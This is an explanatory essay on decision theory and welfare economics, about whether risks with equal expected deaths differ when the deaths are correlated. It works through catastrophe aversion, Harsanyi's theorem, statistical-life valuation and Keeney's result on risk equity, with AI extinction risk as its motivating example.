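# Many deaths at once or spread out: catastrophe aversion and fairness under risk in judging AI

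## How can two risks with the same expected deaths differ?

Governments often compare dangers such as earthquakes, epidemics and nuclear accidents by how many people they are likely to kill. Economists and philosophers have debated for decades whether it also matters if many deaths happen at once. For example, one danger might kill 10% of all people for certain, while another has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing nobody. With eight billion people alive, both come to 800 million *expected deaths*. This figure is the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. Someone who has no idea whether they would be among the victims also faces a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. But the first danger leaves 7.2 billion survivors, while the second has a 10% chance of leaving none.

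The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, the extreme case of people dying together, while its hoped-for benefits include medical advances against diseases that kill people one at a time. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs such benefits against the danger of extinction in an economic model that treats the two risks above as equal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

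### Ten people and three options

For simplicity, suppose a group of ten people, instead of the world's eight billion, must accept one of three options.

- **Option A.** A lottery picks one of the ten, and that person dies. The other nine live.
- **Option B.** Each person rolls a ten-sided die of their own and dies on a 1.
- **Option C.** One person rolls a single ten-sided die for the whole group. On a 1 all ten die, and on any other number all ten live.

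In all three options, each person's risk of death is 10% and the expected number of deaths is 1. Option A causes one death for certain, and option C has a 10% chance of causing ten. For option B, we can add up the ten individual risks of 0.1. This works for any group, because the expected number of deaths always equals the sum of the individual risks, whether or not those risks are correlated.

The options differ in how many deaths can happen at once, and how often.

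| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no death | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| Chance of exactly one death | 100% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Chance of two or more deaths | 0% | 26.4% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten die | 0% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The figures for option B come from multiplying each person's separate chances. The probability that all ten people survive their own roll is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9%. The probability that one particular person dies and the other nine survive is 0.1 times 0.9 to the ninth power. Any of the ten could be the one who dies, so the probability of exactly one death is ten times that, or 38.7%. The remaining 26.4% is the probability of two or more deaths.

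Options B and C differ in whether the individual risks are *independent* or *correlated*. Two people's risks are independent if the probability that one dies is the same whether the other dies or survives, as Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk*, a philosophical survey of the subject. In option B, Ann's probability of dying is 10% whether or not Bob dies. In option C, it is 100% if Bob dies and zero if he survives, so the risks are perfectly correlated. In option A, Ann is safe if the lottery picks Bob, and her risk rises slightly, to one in nine, if it doesn't. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, calls this pattern anti-correlated risk.

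Options A and B look quite different among ten people but nearly the same in a very large group. If eight billion people each faced an independent 10% risk, the death toll would almost certainly be within a hundred thousand or so of 800 million, so option B would be practically the same as 10% of people dying for certain. Option C's death toll does not become predictable in this way, however large the group.

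Knowing each person's risk therefore does not tell a planner how likely many deaths at once are. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a region preparing for an earthquake, with three buildings to protect and a budget that covers two. If the planner protects two buildings fully, exactly one collapses. If the planner splits the budget evenly, each building stands with probability two-thirds, and the number of collapses depends on the epicentre, the soil and how the buildings are aligned. If all three stand or fall together, there is a one-in-three chance of losing them all. Engineers may be able to estimate each building's risk fairly well but not how the risks are linked.

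### Measuring the spread

Economists compare options like these using the *mean-preserving spread*, which Rothschild and Stiglitz set out in *Increasing Risk* in 1970. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from middling outcomes towards the extremes without changing the average. Option C is a mean-preserving spread of option B. If the ten people roll their dice as in option B and three are due to die, we can replace that result, before anyone dies, with a lottery that has a three-in-ten chance of killing all ten and otherwise kills nobody. The average for that result is still three deaths. If we replace every other result in the same way, keeping its average, the overall chance that everyone dies is exactly 10%, which is option C. The same replacement turns option A, or any other pattern of deaths among ten people that averages one, into option C. So option C is as spread out as a risk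 with one expected death in this group can be.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use the notion to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another, generalising definitions that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney gave in 1980. They call a preference for the less spread-out of two risks with equal expected deaths *catastrophe aversion*. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and a planner who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. "Catastrophe" is used here in a technical sense to describe how deaths bunch together, so a risk to ten people can be more catastrophic than another risk to the same ten, even if neither would ordinarily be called a catastrophe.

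Variance and the worst case are simpler measures that are similar to a mean-preserving spread but not equivalent to it. Variance, the average squared distance from the expected number of deaths, is 0 for option A, 0.9 for option B and 9 for option C. A mean-preserving spread always has the larger variance, but as Rheinberger and Treich note, a larger variance does not guarantee a mean-preserving spread. A planner who considered only the worst case would rank options B and C equally, because all ten people can die in both. A catastrophe-averse planner also considers the probability of that outcome, which is one in ten billion for option B and one in ten for option C.

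### From one person's prospects to a ranking for society

Whether the spread ought to matter depends on how one ranks uncertain options in the first place. The usual starting point is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes as an account of how to choose rationally when one is not sure what an act will lead to. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

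EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Under the theory, we should choose the option for which this sum is highest. Let each of the ten people's well-being be 1 if they live and 0 if they die. The zero point can be set anywhere, as Jones notes of his own model, but if death counts as 0, life must have a positive value or nobody would prefer it. Each person's expected utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 under options A, B and C, so none of the ten has a self-interested reason to prefer one option to another.

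A *social criterion* is a rule that ranks risky options for society as a whole. The best known is the utilitarian criterion, which ranks options by the expected sum of everyone's well-being. In option A the sum is certain to be 9. In option C it is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the expected sum is 9. The expected sum in option B is also 9. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) note in *Evaluating life or death prospects* that when the only outcomes are life and death, the utilitarian criterion amounts to minimising expected deaths.

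The tie depends on a step beyond expected utility theory, which is to measure how good an outcome is for society by adding up how good it is for each person. Suppose a planner instead measures the badness of an outcome by the square of the number of deaths, so that two deaths are four times as bad as one. The expected badness is then 1 for option A, 1.9 for option B and 10 for option C. This planner strongly prefers option A and still maximises expected utility, so one can accept averaging over uncertain outcomes and reject adding over people.

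### Three reasons for thinking option C worse

Most people who feel that option C is the worst of the three would probably give more than one reason if asked. These reasons need to be considered separately because they can support different conclusions.

Two risks with the same expected deaths can differ in how the deaths are spread. Someone may think that a chance of losing everybody is worse than the certain loss of one, simply because the deaths come together. Stefánsson starts from a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, although nobody used that word for the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in a single year. To compare the two dangers, Stefánsson imagines that exactly one person dies on the roads each day, and that each day there is also an independent 1-in-155 chance of a train crash that kills 155. Both dangers come to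 one expected death a day, but a catastrophe-averse society would worry more about the trains.

A wider spread of possible death tolls does not obviously make a risk worse. For each victim, dying in a train with 154 others is no greater loss than dying alone in a car. Option C also has a 90% chance that nobody dies, whereas option A guarantees a death. A planner who very much wanted to avoid any death would choose option C, and comparing expected deaths would not show that choice to be wrong, because they are the same for both options.

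**Unfairness between people.** The ten-person example gives little support to the objection that it is unfair to stake everyone's life on one roll of a die. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in all three options. Outcomes are most equal in option C, where all ten live or die together, whereas in option A one person dies and nine live. Bovens considers a version in which three people eat food that may be contaminated. An analyst who cares only about reducing inequality in outcomes prefers the risk under which all three live or die together, while one who cares only about avoiding catastrophe prefers the risk under which exactly one person dies. So a dislike of unequal outcomes, taken alone, is a reason to prefer option C to option A. The chances would be unfair only if option A changed, for instance if everyone knew beforehand which of the ten would die.

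**Losses beyond the deaths.** Some deaths also harm survivors, and the harm can depend on who dies together. Stefánsson's Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. If one dies, the village grieves and copes, but if both die, it has no doctor. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the President and Vice President of the United States do not travel together, for a similar reason. If each flight had a 10% chance of crashing (far above the real risk, but chosen to match the example), flying together would mean a 10% chance of losing both. Flying separately would cut that chance to 1%, but would bring an 18% chance of losing exactly one.

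Consequences for other people can also favour a shared fate. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to be on the defective one. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them are. These are options A and C again, with four people. Schelling thought the family should fly together because that nearly removes the prospect of bereavement.

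The same question becomes much larger when the group is all of humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2025) open *The Paradox of Doom* by remarking that each of us will die, "but we had better not all die on the same day". As long as deaths are staggered, new generations replace the old ones. If everyone dies at once, nobody is born afterwards, and history, culture and whatever the future might have held are lost too. Growiec and Prettner are not sure how much this adds. They suggest that the past may be valuable only for what it offers people now alive, and that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish their own death from everyone's, because both cut their life short in the same way.

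Aversion to this third kind of loss is easy to mistake for a dislike of spread. In another example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million die, so expected deaths are 200 in both cases. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the population of the United States, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200. That may well be right, but a country that had lost two-thirds of its people might no longer function, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra badness comes from the deaths happening together or from the collapse that would follow. The ten-person example avoids this problem because its totals include only the well-being of the ten. Anyone who ranks option C below option A on those totals is objecting to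 the spread itself.

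## Why do models built from individual preferences ignore whether people die together?

Options A, B and C give each of the ten people a 10% chance of dying, so none of the ten has a self-interested reason to prefer one option to another. In many economic models, society has no reason to prefer one either. This follows from a single principle about unanimous preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if we add an assumption about how society ranks risks, ten deaths are exactly ten times as bad as one.

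### When everyone is indifferent

Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, society is indifferent between two risky options if everyone is, and prefers one of them if everyone does. "Ex ante" means that people compare the options before they know how things will turn out.

If each of the ten cares only about their own survival, they are all indifferent between the three options, so by the first half of the principle society must be indifferent too. This holds whether Ann is timid or reckless, because all three options are the same gamble for her. It also doesn't depend on any premise about how society should treat risk.

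The second half of the principle stops a planner from breaking the tie in favour of option A out of catastrophe aversion. If option C's chance of killing everyone falls from 10% to 9.9%, all ten people prefer it to option A, so society must prefer it too. To avoid the certain death of one person, society must accept a 9.9% chance that all ten die. With eight billion people, it must accept a 9.9% chance of human extinction to avoid the certain death of 800 million people picked at random.

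A criterion's *equivalent extinction risk* for a smaller loss is the probability of everyone dying that it ranks as exactly as bad as that loss. If one person in a group of ten is certain to die, the equivalent extinction risk is 10% under the ex ante Pareto principle. It is 1% for a planner who squares the number of deaths, because ten deaths count as 100 and one death counts as 1.

Every *ex ante criterion* also ignores correlation. Such a criterion first works out each person's prospects and then combines them across people, and the first step leaves out who dies with whom. In all three options, each of the ten people has the same prospect, 0.9, so the options tie whether a planner adds these numbers, multiplies them or gives extra weight to the lowest.

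### Harsanyi's theorem

The tie in the example doesn't tell a planner how to compare options that people rank differently. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived an answer from three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
2. Society ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
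3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities:

W = a₁EU₁ + a₂EU₂ + … + aₙEUₙ

Here EU₁ is the first person's expected utility and a₁ is the weight that society gives it. The third assumption alone doesn't guarantee positive weights. For that we need a stronger Pareto principle, under which society also prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

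Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. They use two people who receive fruit, but it also works with lives. Let society's value be 0 if Ann and Bob both die, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the second, only Ann lives on heads and only Bob lives on tails. Ann has a 50% chance of living either way, and so does Bob, so by the third assumption society is indifferent. By the second assumption, society values each toss at the average of its two outcomes:

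½V(both live) + ½ × 0 = ½V(only Ann lives) + ½V(only Bob lives)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of saving both is the value of saving Ann plus the value of saving Bob.

The same argument works for ten people. Compare a lottery that kills three of the ten at random with a 30% chance that all ten die. Each person's risk is 30% in both, so society is indifferent. If society gives ten survivors the value 10 and no survivors the value 0, and doesn't mind which people survive, seven survivors must have the value 7. The same holds for any number of deaths, so society's value must fall in a straight line as deaths increase. The planner who squares deaths satisfies the second assumption but violates the third.

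To cover outcomes other than life and death, we need a scale for each person. We can set Ann's death at 0 and her healthy life at 1. If she is indifferent between being ill for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of health and a 30% chance of death, the illness has a utility of 0.7. When Bob's fate is the same either way, society must also be indifferent, so Ann's contribution to society's total is proportional to her utility. This version of the proof assumes that any fate of Ann's can be combined with any fate of Bob's. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi used that assumption without stating it, and later authors proved the theorem without it.

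The crucial step is the pair of coin tosses, which are options C and A for two people. The two people's outcomes are perfectly correlated in the first toss and perfectly anti-correlated in the second. The third assumption already implies that this difference doesn't matter, so someone who doubts that correlation is irrelevant should not treat the theorem as further evidence that it is. Harsanyi's achievement was to work out how much else follows from that assumption.

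Giving people unequal weights would not make the model sensitive to catastrophe either. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because his theorem alone doesn't require society to treat people equally. But even if Ann counted five times as much as anyone else, everyone's expected utility would still be 0.9 in all three options, so the weighted totals would be equal.

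Harsanyi also reached this conclusion by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place and chooses on that basis. The observer has a 10% chance of being the person who dies under option A and a 10% chance of dying along with everyone else under option C. A self-interested observer is indifferent because they consider only their own risk, which is the same under both options.

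All of this assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is reasonable for a ten-sided die but not for human extinction. People who disagree about the facts can favour the same option for incompatible reasons, which makes their unanimity less persuasive. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend from known probabilities to uncertainty in general. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and the economist Claude d'Aspremont that people are the authority on their own tastes but not on matters of fact.

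### Putting a price on small cuts in risk

Government analysts usually work with money rather than utilities. They ask how much people would pay for a little more safety, and scale the answer up to one expected death avoided. The result is called the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

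Suppose a safety device would cut each of our ten people's risk from 10% to 9.99%, and each would pay $1,000 for it. In option A, the device adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the lottery picks nobody. In option B, it makes each person's own die roll slightly less likely to kill them. In option C, it lowers the chance that everyone dies from 10% to 9.99%. These effects are quite different, but the total willingness to pay is $10,000 in all three cases. The device avoids a thousandth of an expected death, so the price again comes to $10 million per death.

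The reason is visible in the formula for what one person would pay. If Ann has wealth w and a risk of death p, and leaves no bequest, her expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). For a small cut d in her risk, she would pay about v × d, where

v = u(w) / [(1 − p)u′(w)]

and u′(w) is the extra utility that one more dollar would give her. Only Ann's own wealth and her own risk appear in it. Adding up over ten people with the same v gives

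v × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀)

and the sum in brackets is the number of expected deaths avoided. Jones prices extinction risk in this way when he asks how much is worth spending to make AI safer.

The formula is an approximation for small changes in risk. A value of $10 million per life implies that people would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death, but most people don't have $1 million. But this limit applies equally to options A, B and C, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

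Adding up willingness to pay in effect gives the kind of weighted sum Harsanyi derived. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, who will therefore pay more for the same cut in risk and carry more weight in the total. An analyst who dislikes this can apply one average figure to everybody, as agencies often do. Neither method accounts for whether people would die together.

This neutrality is a value judgment. A planner who ranks option A above option C can agree with everyone else about the probabilities, each person's prospects and the price each person would pay, and may also be consistent, as the planner who squares deaths is. The disagreement is over whether unanimous self-interest settles what is best for the group. Supporters of the ex ante Pareto principle can point out that all ten people want the 9.9% version of option C, and that a planner who refuses it cannot name anyone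 whose interests the refusal serves. That is a strong objection, but it assumes that only individuals' interests count. Harsanyi openly held that view, and his social judgments left no room for the separate interests of a state or for cultural values that belong to nobody in particular.

### Do the utilities measure well-being?

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the result was "primarily a representation theorem", a fact about how a ranking can be written down. Utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles. Ann may give her illness a utility of 0.7 because she thinks it is 70% as good as health, or because she thinks it is half as good but dislikes gambling with her life. Adding up utilities that include this dislike of gambling doesn't give total well-being.

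Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how utility and well-being can differ with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher for the equal distribution. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with prioritarianism as long as people are equally cautious in gambling with their own well-being.

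John Weymark argued in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) that expected utility theory concerns only the order in which people rank lotteries. Economists could replace everyone's utilities with any other numbers that keep the order, and society's ranking would then no longer look like a sum. On this view, Harsanyi's formula is a sum only because of a convenient choice of numbers.

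Harsanyi replied by accusing Sen of recommending a "camouflage operation", in which planners maximise the sum of people's utilities while refusing to call it welfare. Greaves grants that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but argues that he was right to. She thinks utilitarians who wrote before modern decision theory had no exact meaning for "twice as much well-being". She compares the phrase to calling one box twice the size of another without saying whether size means side length, face area or volume. If well-being had no exact scale, Harsanyi was free to supply one, and there was no separate quantity for him to confuse with utility.

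Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, address Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent notion of well-being to add up. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being, and suppose that this utilitarian can also rank lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The ranking of riskless outcomes can then be written both as a sum of well-being and as a sum of the utilities that people reveal through gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's situations can vary enough, the two scales can differ only in their zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

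That supposition fails if people are cautious with their own well-being, as in the square-root case. No such utilitarian then exists, because respecting people's preferences about gambles would mean departing from the sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian theorist who would reject the supposition, but a prioritarian has good reason to.

The dispute matters when a policy trades a risk of death against higher incomes, because the result depends on how much well-being the extra income brings. It matters much less for comparing options A and C, where each person either lives or dies. With only two outcomes, any rescaling of utility is linear, and Ann has the same prospect in both options whatever the scale. So A and C would still tie even if Sen and Weymark are right that Harsanyi did not establish utilitarianism.

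### What it costs to break the tie

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, interpret Harsanyi's theorem as a sign of tension between rationality, ex ante Pareto and equity. Ranking options A and C differently requires giving something up, but not every concession makes that ranking possible.

One could drop the assumption that society follows expected utility theory, which the economist Peter Diamond rejected because it makes society indifferent between giving a prize to one person outright and tossing a coin for it. But the tie between options A and C doesn't depend on that assumption, so it remains as long as we keep ex ante Pareto. Dropping the assumption also creates a problem. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) imagines a change in the climate that will either help cold regions and harm hot ones or do the reverse. Everyone now has a well-being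 of 4. After the change, half the world will have 8 and the other half 0, with equal chances of which half gains. Each person's expected well-being is still 4, so a planner who dislikes inequality but looks only at people's prospects finds the change harmless, even though the same planner would consider either possible result worse than no change.

Weakening ex ante Pareto allows the options to differ, but the planner will then sometimes override what everybody wants, as with the 9.9% version of option C. Fleurbaey tries to limit this by keeping the principle where there is no risk and where everyone is certain to end up equally well off, as in option C. That doesn't automatically favour option A. Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they worry about the future generations that would never exist.

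If the worry is about lost descendants, we could count people not yet born. Options A and C would then no longer be equal, since one of them might end the line of descendants. But we would need a view on whether never being born is a loss to anyone, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide because it assumes a fixed population. Counting future people also wouldn't show that dying together is worse in itself, since A and C would be equal again if the ten were never going to have children.

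The remaining possibility is that people care about more than their own survival. They might care about one another, about whether anyone survives, or about being bereaved. The table gives each person's expected utility under simple versions of these concerns, where their own survival is worth 1.

| What each person cares about | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own survival only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
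| Also each other person's survival, worth 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Also that at least one of the ten survives, worth 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Also not outliving any of the others, a loss of 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

If people feel ordinary sympathy for one another, the options are still tied, because each person adds up the others' chances just as a utilitarian planner would. If they want somebody to survive, all ten prefer option A to option C, and the extinction risk they consider as bad as option A falls from 10% to about 6.7%. If they fear bereavement, all ten prefer option C, as Schelling's family did.

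Here society can rank the options differently without overriding anyone. But its ranking then depends on what people happen to care about, so if the ten were indifferent to humanity's survival, society would have to be as well. It also depends on what well-being is. A wish that humanity should outlast us can count if well-being consists in getting what one prefers, but not if it consists only of experiences, since nobody would be alive to regret extinction.

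### Does adding concern for others count the same lives twice?

Fleurbaey excludes concerns about whether people die together by letting each person's utility depend only on their own situation. Fleurbaey and Zuber's framework can include these concerns because it lets a person's well-being depend on what everyone else receives. Whether including them counts something twice depends on exactly what people care about.

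Suppose the safety device costs $1,500 per person. Each person would pay $1,000 for their own safety, so on self-interest alone it isn't worth buying. Now suppose each person also values every dollar of benefit to each of the other nine at ten cents. The others' safety is then worth another $900 to each person, which brings the total to $1,900, more than the cost. But if Ann cares about Bob's well-being as a whole, she also cares that he has to pay $1,500 for something worth $1,000 to him. She then regards the device as a loss of $500 to herself and $50 for each of the others, or $950 in all. Counting people's concern for each other's safety but not for each other's costs would lead the group to buy something that all ten think is a mistake.

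The $900 does belong in the total if Ann wants her neighbours to survive and doesn't mind what they spend on it. All ten would then be glad to buy the device. But a planner might hesitate to count such feelings, because counting them would give more weight to the lives of popular people. A hermit whom nobody cares about would count for less than a neighbour with nine friends, although dying is equally bad for both.

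A wish for humanity to survive is different from sympathy with any of the ten people, so adding it to the total of their own well-being doesn't count anything twice. But some of what present people feel about extinction is concern for their descendants. If a planner's total already includes the descendants' well-being, adding that concern counts those lives twice.

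## Why does avoiding catastrophes conflict with sharing risk equally?

Options A, B and C give all ten people the same 10% risk, but real dangers often fall on some people more than others. People who live near a power plant bear most of the risk of pollution and accidents, while many of those who use its electricity live far away. A planner might reasonably want to share such risks more evenly. But Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a planner whose utility function over deaths reflects this preference cannot also be averse to catastrophes. A companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), uses power plants as its main case and works out which utility functions fit various attitudes to fairness.

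Keeney's planner follows expected utility theory but assigns utilities only to the number of deaths. The argument is easier to follow using badness, which is utility with the sign reversed, so let b(n) be the badness of n deaths, with b(0) = 0 and b(1) = 1. A planner with b(n) = n ranks options by expected deaths. The planner from the earlier sections who squares the number of deaths has b(n) = n².

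Keeney defined two attitudes that such a planner might have. *Risk equity* is a preference for moving risk from a person who faces more of it to a person who faces less, as long as the total stays the same and the first person doesn't end up with less risk than the second. Keeney defined *catastrophe aversion* using gambles that cause either no deaths or one fixed number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers a 10% chance of one death to a 1% chance of ten deaths, although the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both cases.

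### The proof with two people

Suppose Ann lives beside a plant and has a 20% risk of dying, while Bob lives far away and has none. A different design would give each of them an independent 10% risk.

| | Ann 20%, Bob 0% | Ann 10%, Bob 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| Exactly one dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing the risk creates a 1% chance that both die, which could not happen while Bob was safe. It also raises the chance that nobody dies by one percentage point.

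The expected badness is 0.20 if Ann bears all the risk and 0.18 + 0.01 × b(2) if they share it. Sharing is therefore better only if b(2) is less than 2, meaning that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. But a catastrophe-averse planner prefers a 20% chance of one death to a 10% chance of two, so for that planner b(2) must be more than 2. The planner who squares deaths has b(2) = 4 and leaves all the risk with Ann, because sharing it would raise the expected badness from 0.20 to 0.22.

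The same thing happens with any other pair of independent risks. If Ann's risk is p, Bob's is q, and we move an amount d from Ann to Bob, the chance that both die becomes

(p − d)(q + d) = pq + d(p − q − d)

If a transfer doesn't leave Bob at greater risk than the other person, it moves at most half the gap between their risks, so the last term is positive and the chance that both die rises. Expected deaths stay the same, so the chance that nobody dies must rise by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death must fall by twice that amount. The transfer is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the number of deaths.

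Adding more people doesn't change the argument. If n other people die, the total will be n, n + 1 or n + 2 deaths, depending on what happens to Ann and Bob. For the planner to favour sharing the risk for every n, each further death must matter less than the one before. Keeney called such a utility function *risk prone*, because the planner would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one death for certain. The badness per death then falls as the number of deaths grows, but catastrophe aversion requires it to rise.

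### The proof with ten people

To apply this to the ten-person example, we need a fourth option in which the risks are unequal.

- **Option D.** Ann is certain to die. The other nine live.

We can then share Ann's risk among more and more people, keeping their risks independent, until everyone has a 10% risk, which is option B. The last two rows of the table compare the planner who squares the number of deaths with a risk-prone planner who takes its square root.

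| People who share the risk | 1 (option D) | 2 | 5 | 10 (option B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk for each of them | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 25% | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Chance of two or more deaths | 0% | 25% | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| Expected badness, deaths squared | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Expected badness, square root of deaths | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The square-root planner approves of every step towards equal risk, while the planner who squares deaths objects to every step. But the square-root planner also ranks option C best, with an expected badness of only 0.32. This planner's equivalent extinction risk for one certain death is 31.6%, so to prevent a single death, the planner would accept almost a one-in-three chance that all ten die, although each of the ten would much rather take the 10% risk in option A.

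### Is a wish for equal risk a taste for gambling?

That result suggests that the square-root function doesn't describe a concern for fairness. Options A and D are each certain to cause exactly one death, so any planner who looks only at the number of deaths must rank them equally. But in option D everyone knows that Ann will die, while in option A each person has the same 10% risk. Someone who cares about sharing risk should prefer option A.

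Broome (1982) raised this objection in *Equity in Risk Bearing*. He concluded that Keeney's kind of utility function is incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney was wrong to infer that a fair planner must be risk prone. Diamond had made a similar objection to Harsanyi's theorem, using the example of a prize awarded by coin toss.

Keeney's function also favours option B over option A, although individual risks are equal in both. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) put this choice to a sample of people in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, and most preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person.

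Broome's objection does not affect the arithmetic, because moving from option D to option B makes risks more equal and the possible death tolls more spread out whatever the planner's utility function. But a planner can want equal risks without wanting the spread. For example, the planner can apply a square root to each person's chance of survival instead of to the number of deaths. For Ann and Bob, the square roots add up to 1.894 if Ann bears all the risk and 1.897 if they share it, so sharing is slightly better. This method is an ex ante version of prioritarianism.

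In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) found that ex ante prioritarianism favours equal risks, unlike the utilitarian criterion. Adding up what people would pay for safety can also favour equal risks, because people in greater danger will pay more for the same cut in risk. None of these three standard methods is catastrophe averse.

### Measuring fairness separately from deaths

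If one function over deaths can't capture every concern, a planner could score each concern separately and then weigh the scores. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin 1983, published 1985) proposed three scores, one for the number of deaths, one for *ex ante equity* (how equal people's risks are beforehand), and one for *ex post equity* (how equal their fates are afterwards).

Sarin illustrated the method with two people and four lotteries, which correspond to our four options but with a 50% risk instead of 10%. His formulas from that example give the following scores for ten people.

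| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for deaths (share who die, squared) | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Penalty for unequal risks (total distance from the average risk) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Score for equal fates (1 if all live or all die, 0 if half die) | 0.640 | 0.676 | 1 | 0.640 |

Option A now beats option D, as Broome thought it should, because the two differ only in how equal the risks are. If the planner gives equal fates less than a quarter of the weight given to deaths, option A is best, option B second and option C worst. Above a quarter the order reverses, and at exactly a quarter all three are equal. Both formulas square the number of deaths, so making the death toll more variable worsens one score and improves the other in a fixed proportion. A planner who uses these formulas can't value equal fates without becoming more tolerant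 of catastrophes.

Sarin warned against averaging policies' scores for how equally they share risk. Suppose one policy is certain to kill Ann and another is certain to kill Bob, and both are equally unfair. If the planner tosses a coin to choose between them, the average score is still bad, even though each person's risk is now 50% and the unfairness is gone. Sarin therefore scored each lottery as a whole, which means giving up Harsanyi's assumption that society follows expected utility theory.

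Keeney tried to keep expected utility. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), he and Robert Winkler accepted the distinction between equal risks and equal fates. They included both kinds of equality in one utility model alongside loss of life, and argued that analysing a planner's whole decision strategy accounts for the fairness of the process.

Peter Fishburn and Philip Straffin doubted that a few separate scores could capture everything that matters, so in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989) they compared whole patterns of possible deaths. They listed conditions that a fair ranking might satisfy and identified the largest sets of these conditions that can hold together. One condition implies that a planner needs to know only each person's risk and the probability of each death toll. Fully describing a risk to ten people takes 1,023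 numbers, because there are 1,024 possible groups of victims and their probabilities add up to 1, but this condition reduces the total to 19.

Some of the lost information could matter. Suppose the ten people live in two villages of five, and exactly two of them will die. A lottery could pick one victim from each village, or pick a village and then two victims from it. Everyone's risk is 20% in both lotteries, but in the second, one village suffers both deaths. Fishburn and Straffin noticed this kind of concern, and Fishburn and Sarin (1991), in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, developed it into a theory of how deaths are distributed over groups.

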